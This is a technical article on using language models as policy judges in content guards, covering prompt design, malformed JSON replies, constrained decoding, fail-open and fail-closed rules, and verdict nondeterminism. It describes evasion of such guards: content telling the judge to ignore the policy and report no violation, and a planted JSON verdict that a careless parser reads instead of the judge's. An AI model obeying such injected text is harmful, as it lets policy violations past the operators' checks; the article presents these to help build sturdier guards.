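# Language models as policy judges: varying verdicts, malformed JSON replies and what to do when the guard fails

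## How a language model applies a policy and what its reply sets off

Online services have long used software to screen what people post, send or ask for. Older screening software matches patterns, such as the sixteen digits of a card number, or uses classifiers trained on labelled examples. Many services now use a large language model for this. A program gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and asks whether the content breaks the policy. The content may be a user's message, another model's answer, or an action that a software agent is about to take, such as deleting a file.

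The model in this role is the judge, and its answer on one item is the verdict, which may be a label, a score or both. A program around the judge sends the request, reads the reply, applies a decision rule, and determines what happens when no readable reply arrives. This program, not the judge, does any blocking. The judge and the program together make up the guard. People who ask whether "the model" is reliable usually need to know whether the guard is, because a guard can be unreliable even when its judge is good.

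### One request through the gateway

In an invented example, a gateway server sits between a company's customers and its support assistant. It handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 (1%) break the company's policy. Rule R4 of the policy forbids requests for another customer's personal data. A customer writes that her sister also has an account and asks which address the company has for her sister.

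The gateway first builds a prompt. This commonly joins a task instruction, the policy and the content into a single text, as in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), and the model derives a probability for each possible label from it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers two open-weight models trained to apply whatever policy they receive, puts the policy in the system message (the slot for the operator's instructions) and the content in the user message. The separation matters because the content can contain its own instructions, such as to ignore the policy and report no violation. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) built a guard that keeps passwords and confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants. Their policy file includes an instruction to treat the user's message only as content to classify.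 The file has 106 lines, about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and contains the reply format, eight categories, the decision criteria and twelve examples.

The judge then writes its reply, one token after another. The gateway has asked for JSON, a plain-text format in which a program can find named fields:

`{"rule_id": "R4", "reason": "Asks for another customer's address.", "risk": 82}`

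A schema defines what such a reply must contain. `rule_id` must be the identifier of a rule or empty, `reason` must be text, and `risk` must be a whole number from 0 to 100. A parser turns the reply into values the program can use, and a further check compares them with the schema. Some providers can also enforce the schema while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. Finally, the gateway applies the threshold rule and blocks any request with a risk of 70 or more. The sister's address scores 82, so the request never reaches the assistant.

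The judge generated the 82 as likely next text, just as it generated the words in `reason`, and nothing in that process makes it an 82% chance of a violation. Products differ on what the judge should return. In Bifrost's *Prompt Guardrails*, the documentation of a commercial gateway, an ordinary language model returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a short reason, while a separate kind of "decision model" returns a probability that the gateway compares with a threshold. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a guard close to the one in the example, with scores from 0 to 100, except that a high score is good and the default rule blocks below 80. Moving a threshold between LiteLLM's guard and the one in the example without reversing the scale will block harmless requests and let harmful ones through.

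### A policy in the prompt, or categories fixed in training

With a classifier trained on fixed categories, the training settles what counts as a violation. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the usual examples, come with definitions of violence, harassment and the like. A company that also wants to catch "unreleased product roadmaps" has to collect labelled examples and train again. With the policy in the prompt, the company edits a text file; Park and colleagues needed about 15 minutes and ten added lines to get from their first draft to their final policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) sets out what this demands of the judge: both the number of policies and their wording may change with every request, so the judge must apply rules that were absent from its training. (The two kinds shade into each other. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, describe Llama Guard's categories as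 configurable, where OpenAI and Park and colleagues call them fixed.)

In the test by Park and colleagues, the judge plainly used the policy text. They had gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small model from October 2025, classify 927 synthetic prompts. It was right on 96.8% of them with the full policy and on 64.6% with a one-line instruction to allow, block or review. The same policy helped a weaker model much less. Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64.1% of the prompts that deserved blocking, against 96.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Park and colleagues' abstract gives the range across four models as 86.4 to 96.5%, which is true only if Llama is left out.

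*LPG* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which judges that reason in free prose tend to skim the policy and rely instead on notions of safety from their training. This is dangerous for rules that a company had to write down because nobody would guess them. For example, a question about a sister's address sounds like ordinary family business and is a violation only because of R4.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat these models reasoning from a policy. The same evaluation gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the labels under every policy matched. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. That is a strict measure, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking did no better at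 43.2%, but the results are a reason to avoid pasting a whole rulebook into one prompt. Reasoning over a policy is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that its internal policy-reading model then examines. The two kinds of model therefore often work in the same guard.

### Before, during and after the main model's work

The example gateway checks each request before the assistant starts. A blocked request therefore requires only the judge's call, but every customer has to wait for the verdict. In the PolicyGuard test, half the verdicts took longer than 669 milliseconds. One in twenty took longer than 2.4 seconds, which would be 5,000 requests a day for a service that handles 100,000.

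To avoid delaying the answer, a guard can run the judge alongside the main model and discard the answer if the judge rejects the request. LiteLLM offers this as one of its modes, and OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes it as the default for checks on user input. However, the main model may have used tokens or run tools before the verdict arrives. In a support chat this wastes a little money, but an agent that sends email may already have sent the message.

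A check that runs after the main model has answered can catch a reply that breaks the policy even though the question looked innocent. Agents also need checks partway through their work. In OpenAI's toolkit, the input check runs only for the first agent in a chain and the output check only for the last, so OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a check at each tool that has side effects, with a pause for human approval before the sensitive ones. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal judge after the fact, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in when the verdict arrives.

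### What can come back

When the gateway calls its judge, any of eight things can happen.

| What comes back | At the gateway | What the program sees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Risk 82 for the sister's address | A valid reply |
| Wrong verdict | Risk 15 for the same request | A valid reply |
| Verdict that changes on repetition | Risk 72 on one call, 68 on the next | A valid reply each time |
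| Malformed reply | `"risk": "high"`, or chatter around the JSON | A failed parse or schema check |
| Refusal to judge | An apology, or no text at all | A successful call without a verdict |
| Reply cut off by the token limit | Text that stops in the middle of `reason` | A successful call with incomplete JSON |
| Service error | Too many requests, or a fault at the provider | An error code |
| Silence | Nothing | Only its own clock |

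A format check cannot distinguish a correct verdict from a wrong or unstable one, because all three are well-formed JSON with a number in range. It takes test items with known answers to find the wrong verdicts and repeated calls to find the unstable ones.

Some of the instability is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens, where *T* is a setting called temperature. Lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge gives "72" a probability of 60% and "68" a probability of 40%. The gateway then blocks that request on six calls in ten, rising to about seven in ten at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so it should return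 72 every time, though other causes of variation remain.

Refusals and cut-off replies are easy to overlook because the call itself succeeds. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide to the ways a Claude model's reply can end, a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, and is marked only in a separate field, so a program that checks only for error codes will miss it. Judges probably meet refusals more often than most applications do, since their input is full of the material that providers' safety filters look for. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, which documents a feature that makes replies follow a schema, lists refusals and token limits as the cases in which a reply may not match. The token limit is a particular hazard for judges that reason before they answer, and OpenAI advises users of gpt-oss-safeguard ideally not to cap the output. The hazard is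 greater at the example gateway because `risk` is the last field, so a long `reason` can use up the tokens before the model writes the one number the threshold rule needs.

Each row of the table from the malformed reply down to silence leaves the gateway without a usable verdict, so it must either let the request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Suppose this happens on 1% of calls, and violations are no more likely than other requests to cause it. Of the 1,000 requests a day without a verdict, about 10 break the policy. A gateway that fails open lets those 10 through, while one that fails closed also blocks about 990 legitimate customer requests. LiteLLM's guard fails open, and PolicyGuard fails closed.

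Setting names can mislead. OpenAI's Guardrails library has a default called "Fail-Safe Mode" that treats a broken check as no violation, so the guard fails open. A guard can also fail open by accident. In JavaScript, `risk >= 70` is false when `risk` is missing or holds the word "high", so a gateway that uses this comparison to block requests will allow the request if it skips the schema check.

### Accuracy, consistency and availability

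A judge's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer under the policy. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks a model to translate a French sentence that praises smoking as one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering, and the model translates it faithfully. The benchmark's policy counts reproducing harmful content in translation as a violation. MD-Judge labelled the answer unsafe, while YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe. Many people would agree with YuFeng-XGuard, so accuracy means little until someone specifies the policy. Yang and colleagues also ran each judge with its own recommended prompt, so some of the errors they count may come from differences between policies.

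The rarer violations are, the larger the share of a guard's blocks that are mistakes, even if its error rates stay the same. On PolicyGuard's test set, where about 40% of the prompts deserved blocking, the guard missed 13 of the 368 violations and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless prompts. At the same rates, it would miss about 35 of the gateway's 1,000 violations a day and block about 3,000 harmless requests, so about three out of four blocked requests would be harmless.

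A judge is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it sees the same item. Consistency is easy to measure, because you don't need to know the right answers, and easy to mistake for quality. If the gateway's judge gives the sister's address a risk of 15 on a hundred calls out of a hundred, it is perfectly consistent and always wrong, and calling it again will not help. Calling a different judge may not help either. Yang and colleagues had models write acrostics in which the first characters of the lines spell out a harmful phrase. The best of seven judges caught fewer than 14% of the unsafe results, and the worst caught fewer than 1%. PolyGuard consistently made the opposite error on three kinds of role-play prompt, flagging at least 98% of the safe answers.

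Availability is the share of calls that return a usable verdict in time. Even if a judge makes no errors, an hour's outage leaves the gateway to handle some 4,000 requests on its own. Published scores tend not to show this. NeMo Guard, another of the seven judges, gave 625 unreadable outputs on 35,508 answers, which Yang and colleagues report but exclude from its accuracy. At the gateway, the same rate would leave about 1,800 requests a day without a verdict, more than the number of violations. In the PolicyGuard test, 93 of the 927 replies were not valid JSON, three times the number of wrong verdicts. Park and colleagues describe a design that blocks whenever a reply fails to parse, but in the test they recovered those replies with a fallback extraction step, so their 96.8% applies only to a guard with that step. Without it, the outcome of one request in ten would have depended on the failure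 rule instead of the judge.

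## Asking for a reply that a program can read, and checking it

A developer can reduce the number of malformed replies by changing how the program asks for JSON. The simplest way is to ask for it in the prompt. Many providers also offer a JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee syntactically valid JSON of any shape. JSON mode alone is too weak for a guard, because it allows the reply `{"danger": "high"}` when the gateway's threshold rule needs a number in a field called `risk`. With constrained decoding, the developer submits the schema along with the prompt, and the serving software enforces it while the model writes. OpenAI offers both JSON mode and schema enforcement, and recommends enforcing the schema wherever the model supports it.

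### What comes back when only the prompt asks

When only the prompt asks for JSON, failures come mostly from the text models add around it. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had 37 conversational models, mostly from 2024, judge 15 inoffensive items about damage to a brand's reputation. They set the temperature to 0.5 to bring out variation and asked for four formats: an explanation with the verdict at the end, a verdict in double square brackets, a JSON object somewhere in the reply, and a JSON object alone. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and included the object, but only a few consistently returned the object alone. Thirty of the 37 models included valid JSON in at least 90% of their replies, which with 15 items allows a single failure. A program could have handled those 30 by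 searching each reply for the object, but would have had trouble with most of them if it parsed the whole reply.

The usual wrapping is a code fence, the pair of triple backticks that marks code in a chat window. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,319 arithmetic problems with a short prompt that asked for an object with the keys `reasoning` and `answer`. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o fenced their replies so consistently that none parsed, although 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were right. The paper's tool, which rewrites a prompt based on such failures, raised the share of replies that were both right and readable to 87.4% for Gemma and 95.2% for GPT-4o. Deleting the fence in the parser would have done about as well, since the 88.4% and 95.7% come from a fallback parser that ignores it.

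Other faults are in the JSON object itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces into field names and labels. Backslashes also cause errors because JSON gives them a special meaning. On harder mathematics, where the prompt suggested writing formulas in a notation that uses many backslashes, Llama 3.1 8B returned valid JSON only 47.4% of the time. The same problem occurs when a judge quotes the content in `reason`, because an unescaped `C:\Users` makes the whole reply unparseable.

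Some replies parse correctly but contain a label that wasn't among the options. Biskupski and Kleber asked models to label two statements as `similar` or `not_similar`, and GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral-NeMo 12B sometimes answered `somewhat_similar`.

The share of readable replies depends on the content being judged as well as on the model. In a larger test at temperature 0, most of the 12 best models formatted about 99% of their replies correctly. On a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), models of up to 32 billion parameters formatted only 74% to 85% correctly when given the longest of the three judge prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally refused to judge harmful material. The content filters in front of o1, o1-mini and o3-mini blocked so many items that Biskupski and Kleber dropped those models. A developer who tests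 on polite messages will therefore overestimate the share of readable replies.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) put the schema in the prompt and asked 21 models to extract facts from 5,000 text records. GPT-5.4 followed the schema on 99.97% of the records. GPT-OSS-20B, from the same family as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, returned unparseable JSON on 659 records (13.2%). That is close to the one reply in ten that Park and colleagues had to rescue.

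### How constrained decoding excludes tokens

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method. When a request brings a new schema, the software first converts it into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are valid. It then repeats the same steps for every token:

1. From the grammar and the text so far, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid reply.
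2. The model computes its score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
3. The software sets the probability of every excluded token to zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

The formula for a token's probability stays the same, except that the sum now runs over the permitted tokens only. Suppose the gateway's judge would begin 50% of its replies with "Sure", 30% with a code fence and 20% with `{`. The schema permits only `{`, so every reply begins with `{`. Later, after `"risk": `, the judge might assign probabilities of 60% to "high", 30% to "82" and 10% to "15". The schema excludes "high", so "82" rises to 75% and "15" to 25%. The ratio between them stays at three to one, so the constraint does not help the judge choose the right number.

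However, the software checks only whether each token can still lead to a valid reply, and this can change the meaning of a number. Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 1 and is about to write 0.9, but the schema requires a whole number. The software permits the `0` and then excludes the decimal point. JSON doesn't allow more digits after a leading zero, so the number has to end there. The reply contains `"risk": 0`, which is valid, and the gateway lets the request through. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a model starts to write 89,000, cannot write the comma and ends up with 890000.

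How much the constraint adds depends on the model. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%. OpenAI had trained gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to follow schemas, and it scored 93% without the constraint and 100% with it.

Constrained decoding can slow replies down or speed them up, depending on the software. Galeone and colleagues found that it made replies take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without a constraint. Guidance cut this to between 6 and 9 by skipping ahead where the schema allows only one continuation, while the engine in llama.cpp took 27 to 30 and Outlines 30 to 47. A new schema also causes a delay, which OpenAI put at under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. The gateway's operators should send a test request after every change of schema so that the first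 customer doesn't have to wait.

### Where the guarantee lapses

OpenAI promises that developers who use its schema feature need not validate replies or retry malformed ones. Refusals and replies cut off by the token limit are exceptions, and the program has to check for each separately. In OpenAI's example of a refusal, the field that records why generation ended contains "stop", as it would for an ordinary finished reply, and only the `refusal` field shows that there is no verdict. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI also said that replies may break the schema when a model calls several functions at once, which matters if the judge returns its verdict as a function call.

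Constraining the output can itself make a reply run to the token limit. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog, calls the failures of constrained output "rarer but more catastrophic". When the model goes wrong, it can keep producing technically valid text without ever closing the object. The caller may wait a minute for the reply to hit the limit and then pay for all the tokens. In a guard with a two-second time limit, this failure would appear as a timeout.

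Sometimes the provider was never enforcing the schema. At Groq, another provider, `strict` is false by default, and Groq's *Structured Outputs* recommends that mode only to developers who can handle occasional validation errors. A developer who doesn't set `strict` to true gets a judge that mostly follows the schema and probably passes a short test.

Engines also differ in how much of a schema they enforce. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks with JSONSchemaBench, a collection of 9,558 real schemas. OpenAI's framework accepted 89% of a set of simple function-call schemas but only 9% of the hardest set they tried. It produced valid output for 92 to 100% of the schemas it accepted, depending on the set. Rejecting the other schemas is cautious, and it gives developers an error message before any customer is involved. XGrammar rejected far fewer schemas, but on the official JSON Schema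 test suite it allowed invalid output in 38 of 45 feature categories, compared with one for Guidance. A schema that contains `"maximum": 100` may therefore not stop a judge from writing 900. Guidance's good results deserve some caution because the benchmark is kept in the Guidance project's own repository, and all these engines may have changed since early 2025.

In one small test, turning enforcement on lowered the share of valid replies for one of three models. Singh and colleagues ran the models on 115 meeting transcripts, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it as well. The share of valid replies rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The drop may be due to chance, since it amounts to about seven transcripts, or to replies being cut off, since the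 schemas were elaborate and the output limit was 2,048 tokens. The gateway's schema is far simpler. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep the schema check in the program after turning enforcement on.

### Valid JSON with the wrong value in it

A reply that follows the schema can still contain wrong values. Singh and colleagues tested how well 21 models extracted values from text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts. Across all three, every model returned valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The scoring is strict, and "United States" counts as an error where the expected answer is "American". Every value in an invalid reply also scores zero, so the scores combine formatting failures with wrong values. On text, GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.5%. Dividing each figure by the model's share of valid replies gives about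 81% and 83%, so most of the gap between them comes from formatting. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth. The percentages don't carry over to a guard, because the benchmark tests extraction and not policy judgment, where a risk score such as 82 has no exact right answer.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested whether enforcing a schema makes a model's answers worse. It used three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Each model received every problem twice, once with a request for JSON in the prompt and once with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer.

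| Three small models, 3,000 replies per method | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answers, readable or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Replies both right and usable | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Replies valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that needs answers to be both correct and usable loses only one percentage point here, because the prompt-only method returns many correct answers in broken JSON. The last row matters most for a guard, because a valid but wrong verdict doesn't trigger the failure rule the way a malformed reply does.

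In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, both with the prompt alone and with a schema enforced. Every reply was valid JSON under both methods, so broken JSON can't explain the difference in accuracy. With the prompt alone, 91.5% of the entries were right, compared with 48.0% with the schema enforced. Of the 104 wrong entries under the schema, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which is a concern for a guard whose whole decision depends on one number. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

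Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve three kinds of reasoning task and return objects with a `reasoning` field followed by an `answer` field. On arithmetic, the model was right 80.1% of the time without a constraint and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, the constrained runs matched the unconstrained run or beat it by up to 3.3 points.

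The studies differ in model size and in how much room the models had to reason, and both probably matter. Ray again found a loss at 3 billion parameters, with accuracy falling from 39.0% to 23.7%, but in a smaller study of four models, a schema with a rationale field scored 36.5%, against 31.5% for the prompt-only request. SmolLM2, one of Ray's three original models, gained from the constraint, and its accuracy also changed with the serving engine. For larger models, there is little evidence beyond the test by Singh and colleagues on 115 transcripts, where enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

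Galeone and colleagues report much worse results for constrained decoding. Qwen 2.5 7B gave correct, readable answers on 74.3% of problems with the short prompt and on 32.8% with a JSON grammar. However, the prompts in their constrained runs contained no format instructions. Singh and colleagues kept the schema in the prompt and saw no such drop. For a large hosted judge, it is sensible to describe the schema in the prompt and also enforce it. Anyone who runs a judge of a few billion parameters should first compare both methods on items with known answers.

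### How drift makes the threshold rule misfire

Schema drift happens because schemas, prompts, models and parsers change at different times. The gateway allows any request whose `risk` fails the "at least 70" test, whatever the reason.

| What arrives | What a careless program does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `"risk_score": 82`, after someone renames the field | Finds no `risk` and fills in 0 | Allowed |
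| `"risk": 0.9`, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Compares 0.9 with 70 | Allowed |
| `"risk": NaN` | Compares NaN with 70, which is always false | Allowed |
| The label `unsafe` | Searches the reply for "safe" and finds it | Allowed |
| The label `not_harmful` | Searches the reply for "harmful" and finds it | Blocked |

None of these produces an error. After the renaming in the top row, all 100,000 requests a day pass, including the 1,000 violations, and the logs contain only successful calls and valid JSON.

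NaN stands for "not a number", the value that programming languages give to an undefined result. Standard JSON doesn't allow it, but Python's built-in parser accepts it by default, and JavaScript produces it when a program converts the word "high" to a number. A range check that rejects a risk below 0 or above 100 will pass NaN, because both comparisons are false. The program should instead accept a risk only if it is at least 0 and at most 100.

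The last two rows use real labels. Llama Guard 3 answers `safe` or `unsafe`, and Biskupski and Kleber's judges answered `harmful` or `not_harmful`. A text search for `safe` also matches `unsafe`, so it can mistake an unsafe verdict for a safe one, while a search for `harmful` also matches `not_harmful` and can make the opposite mistake. A program written for one judge may therefore misread every verdict from another.

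A change of model is the most obvious source of drift. The prompt that got usable JSON from Qwen 2.5 7B most of the time got none from GPT-4o. If a provider points an existing model name at a new version, the gateway can face a similar change overnight, even if nobody at the company has edited anything. A strict parser makes the problem visible by reporting many malformed replies, whereas a forgiving one may turn those replies into zeros.

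Changes to libraries are less visible. A new serving engine may enforce fewer features of the same schema, as the gap between XGrammar and Guidance suggests. The program's own definitions can also become outdated. OpenAI's guide shows a TypeScript program that labels the parsed reply with the type it expects, next to a comment that the type and the schema must stay in sync. TypeScript checks such labels only when it compiles the code, so if the schema changes and the type doesn't, a missing `risk` reaches the comparison, where it counts as less than 70.

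Default values cause trouble for a similar reason. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, a small vendor's guide, advises developers to define a fallback for missing data, such as 0 for a sum of money that does not apply. That is reasonable in an invoice, but a guard that fills in 0 for a missing score will treat the request as one the judge found harmless.

Constrained decoding can hide a mistake in a policy update. Suppose the company adds a rule R9 to the policy in the prompt but forgets to add it to the schema's list of permitted rules. Without a constraint, the judge writes `R9` and the schema check rejects the reply, so somebody notices. Constrained decoding excludes `R9`, so the judge has to pick another entry from the list, possibly the one for "no rule", and the reply passes the check. To prevent this, the company can keep one definition of the rules and generate the prompt, the schema and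 the parser's list from it.

### A stricter schema and a parser to go with it

The following schema would make the gateway's judge harder to misread:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["schema_version", "reason", "rule_id", "risk"],
  "properties": {
    "schema_version": {"const": "7"},
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "rule_id": {"enum": ["none", "R1", "R2", "R3", "R4"]},
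    "risk": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
  }
}
```

Every field is required, with no defaults. The prompt defines a risk of 0 as clearly permitted and 100 as a clear violation. It also instructs the judge to name a rule when the risk is 20 or more and to write `none` below that, so the parser can check the rule field against the risk score.

```text
function read_verdict(response):
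    if the call failed:                      return NO_VERDICT("service error")
    if response contains a refusal:          return NO_VERDICT("refusal")
    if response did not end normally:        return NO_VERDICT("cut off")

    text = response.text without surrounding whitespace
    if text is a single code fence:          text = contents of the fence

    obj = parse_json(text), rejecting NaN, Infinity and repeated fields
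    if that failed or obj is not an object:  return NO_VERDICT("not JSON")

    if the fields of obj are not exactly
       schema_version, reason, rule_id, risk:

return NO_VERDICT("wrong fields")
    if obj.schema_version is not "7":        return NO_VERDICT("wrong version")
    if obj.reason is not text:               return NO_VERDICT("bad reason")
    if obj.rule_id is not in RULE_IDS:       return NO_VERDICT("unknown rule")
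    if obj.risk is not a whole number:       return NO_VERDICT("bad risk")
    if not (0 <= obj.risk <= 100):           return NO_VERDICT("out of range")
    if (obj.rule_id == "none") != (obj.risk < 20):

return NO_VERDICT("contradiction")
    return VERDICT(obj)

result = read_verdict(response)
if result is NO_VERDICT:      apply the failure rule
else if result.risk >= 70:    block
else:                         allow
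```

This program passes a request as harmless only if every check succeeds. Anything unexpected goes to the failure rule with a reason attached, so operators can count how often each kind occurs. Labels must match an entry in the list exactly, which removes the problem with "safe" and "unsafe".

Comparing `rule_id` with `risk` catches changes of scale that the range check misses. A judge that has switched to a scale from 0 to 1 may return a risk of exactly 1 for a certain violation. That passes the range check because it is a whole number in the permitted range, and only the `R4` beside it shows that something is wrong. The comparison also catches a 0.9 that constrained decoding has shortened to 0. However, it rejects some usable verdicts, because a judge will sometimes name a rule and give it a risk of 18.

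The version field shows whether the schema sent with the request matches the parser that reads the reply. It doesn't show whether the model has changed, because a new model will copy the same "7". To detect a model change, the gateway should log the model name returned with each reply, which in OpenAI's examples is an exact dated version, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

### Whether the reason should come before the verdict

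The schema puts `reason` ahead of `risk` because a model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the number only if it comes first. Biskupski and Kleber tested this by giving 30 models the same basic prompt in two versions, one asking for the explanation first and the other for the verdict first. Putting the verdict first made the judges slightly worse on average, and the effect was clearer in small models.

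Ray's small study may also be relevant, though it compares having a rationale with having none. Four models got 26.8% of answers right with an answer-only schema and 36.5% with a rationale ahead of the answer. They reached 40.7% when they reasoned freely and put the answer into JSON afterwards, a pattern that Ray calls "reason free, constrain late". The study used only 20 problems per type of task, so its figures justify trying the pattern but little more. In Biskupski and Kleber's results, by contrast, a prompt that let the judge write a free assessment before the JSON did worse and less consistently than the prompts with detailed criteria or worked examples. That prompt also made the judge answer the user's question itself first, which may explain the weaker results.

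The drawbacks of putting the reason first are mostly practical. A long `reason` delays the verdict and makes the reply more likely to reach the token limit. Biskupski and Kleber limited the explanation to 50 words, and the gateway can do the same. The verdict may also contradict a good reason. Qwen2.5 7B, judging an answer about stealing works of art, wrote that the answer did not completely avoid information that thieves could misuse, then labelled it `not_illegal`. After their tool had improved the prompts, Galeone and colleagues found such contradictions in 1.5 to 1.8% of the arithmetic and mathematics replies that were valid but wrong.

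Most judges should therefore give the reason first and keep it short. This order helps less when a judge reasons in a separate stage before it starts the JSON, so for those judges it may be worth testing a format that puts `risk` first.

### Which repairs keep the meaning

Removing a code fence is safe because the fence lies outside the JSON object, so the verdict doesn't change. Removing a stray space from a label, as Biskupski and Kleber did for Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also safe if the result matches one permitted label exactly. Doubling an invalid backslash inside `reason` changes only the explanation.

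Extracting a JSON object from surrounding text is harmless in most programs, but it is risky with a judge, which often quotes the content it examines. An attacker can write a message that contains a complete object with the right version, the rule `none` and a risk of 0. If the judge repeats the message before giving its own verdict, a parser that takes the first object it finds will read the attacker's. The pseudocode therefore accepts a reply only if it contains a single object and nothing else. This rule also rejects some usable replies, like those that Park and colleagues recovered with their extraction step. A developer whose judge often adds text around the object should try constrained decoding before loosening the parser.

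Some repairs replace the verdict with a guess. If a reply breaks off after `"risk": 8`, adding the missing bracket gives a valid object with a risk of 8, but the full number may have been 82. Turning "high" into 90 makes up a number. Multiplying 0.9 by 100 is right if the judge has switched to a scale of 0 to 1, but badly wrong if the score was already out of 100. In all these cases the program should record that it has no usable verdict and, if there is time, ask the judge again.

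## How much a verdict varies when nothing changes

A second call to the judge can replace a malformed reply with a valid one, but it can also return a different verdict on a request the judge has already scored. Even when the policy, content and prompt are identical, the risk score may be 72 on one call and 68 on the next. These differences come from the random choice of tokens, rounding in the server's arithmetic, and changes the provider makes without renaming the model.

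### Random choice between tokens

At any temperature above 0, chance affects which token the judge writes. If the request leaves out the temperature, the provider applies its own default, which is often 1.0.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev, the open-source safety evaluation tool built by Japan's AI Safety Institute, set neither a temperature nor a seed for the language model that marks answers as pass or fail. On items near the boundary, disagreement over 20 identical runs reached about 50%, which is the maximum for a pass/fail verdict and no more stable than tossing a coin.

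Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still varied even with `top_k` at 1, which allows only the most likely token to be chosen. Sampling is therefore not the only cause, though seven borderline items can't show how often a judge flips on ordinary traffic.

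Some newer models no longer accept temperature 0. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the temperature setting, and according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Opus 4.7, later Opus models and Sonnet 5 return error 400 for any temperature other than the default. The guide adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Kimi K2.6 also rejects temperature 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026).

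*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested automatic grading. Over five runs on the same homework, gpt-4.1, which allows temperature 0, gave 15 of 23 students the same total every time. The gpt-5 models required a temperature of at least 1. gpt-5 gave only 3 students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The models differ in more than temperature, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

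For a guard, the error is a more urgent problem than the lost stability. If the gateway's operators switch to a newer Claude model and leave temperature 0 in the request, every call fails, and a gateway that fails open lets all 100,000 daily requests through unchecked. Anthropic warns that most client libraries still define the temperature field, so a type check won't catch the mistake.

### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

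Temperature 0 removes the random draw, so any remaining variation must come from the scores the model computes for each token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the best account of how this happens.

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers this way for every token it writes.

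The order of the additions changes because a server processes many customers' requests in batches of varying size. When the batch is large, each processor core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one request's sum across several cores and then combine the partial sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours.

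A GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data returns the same result to the last bit, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that replies vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same batch again would produce exactly the same replies, but a customer controls only one request in the batch.

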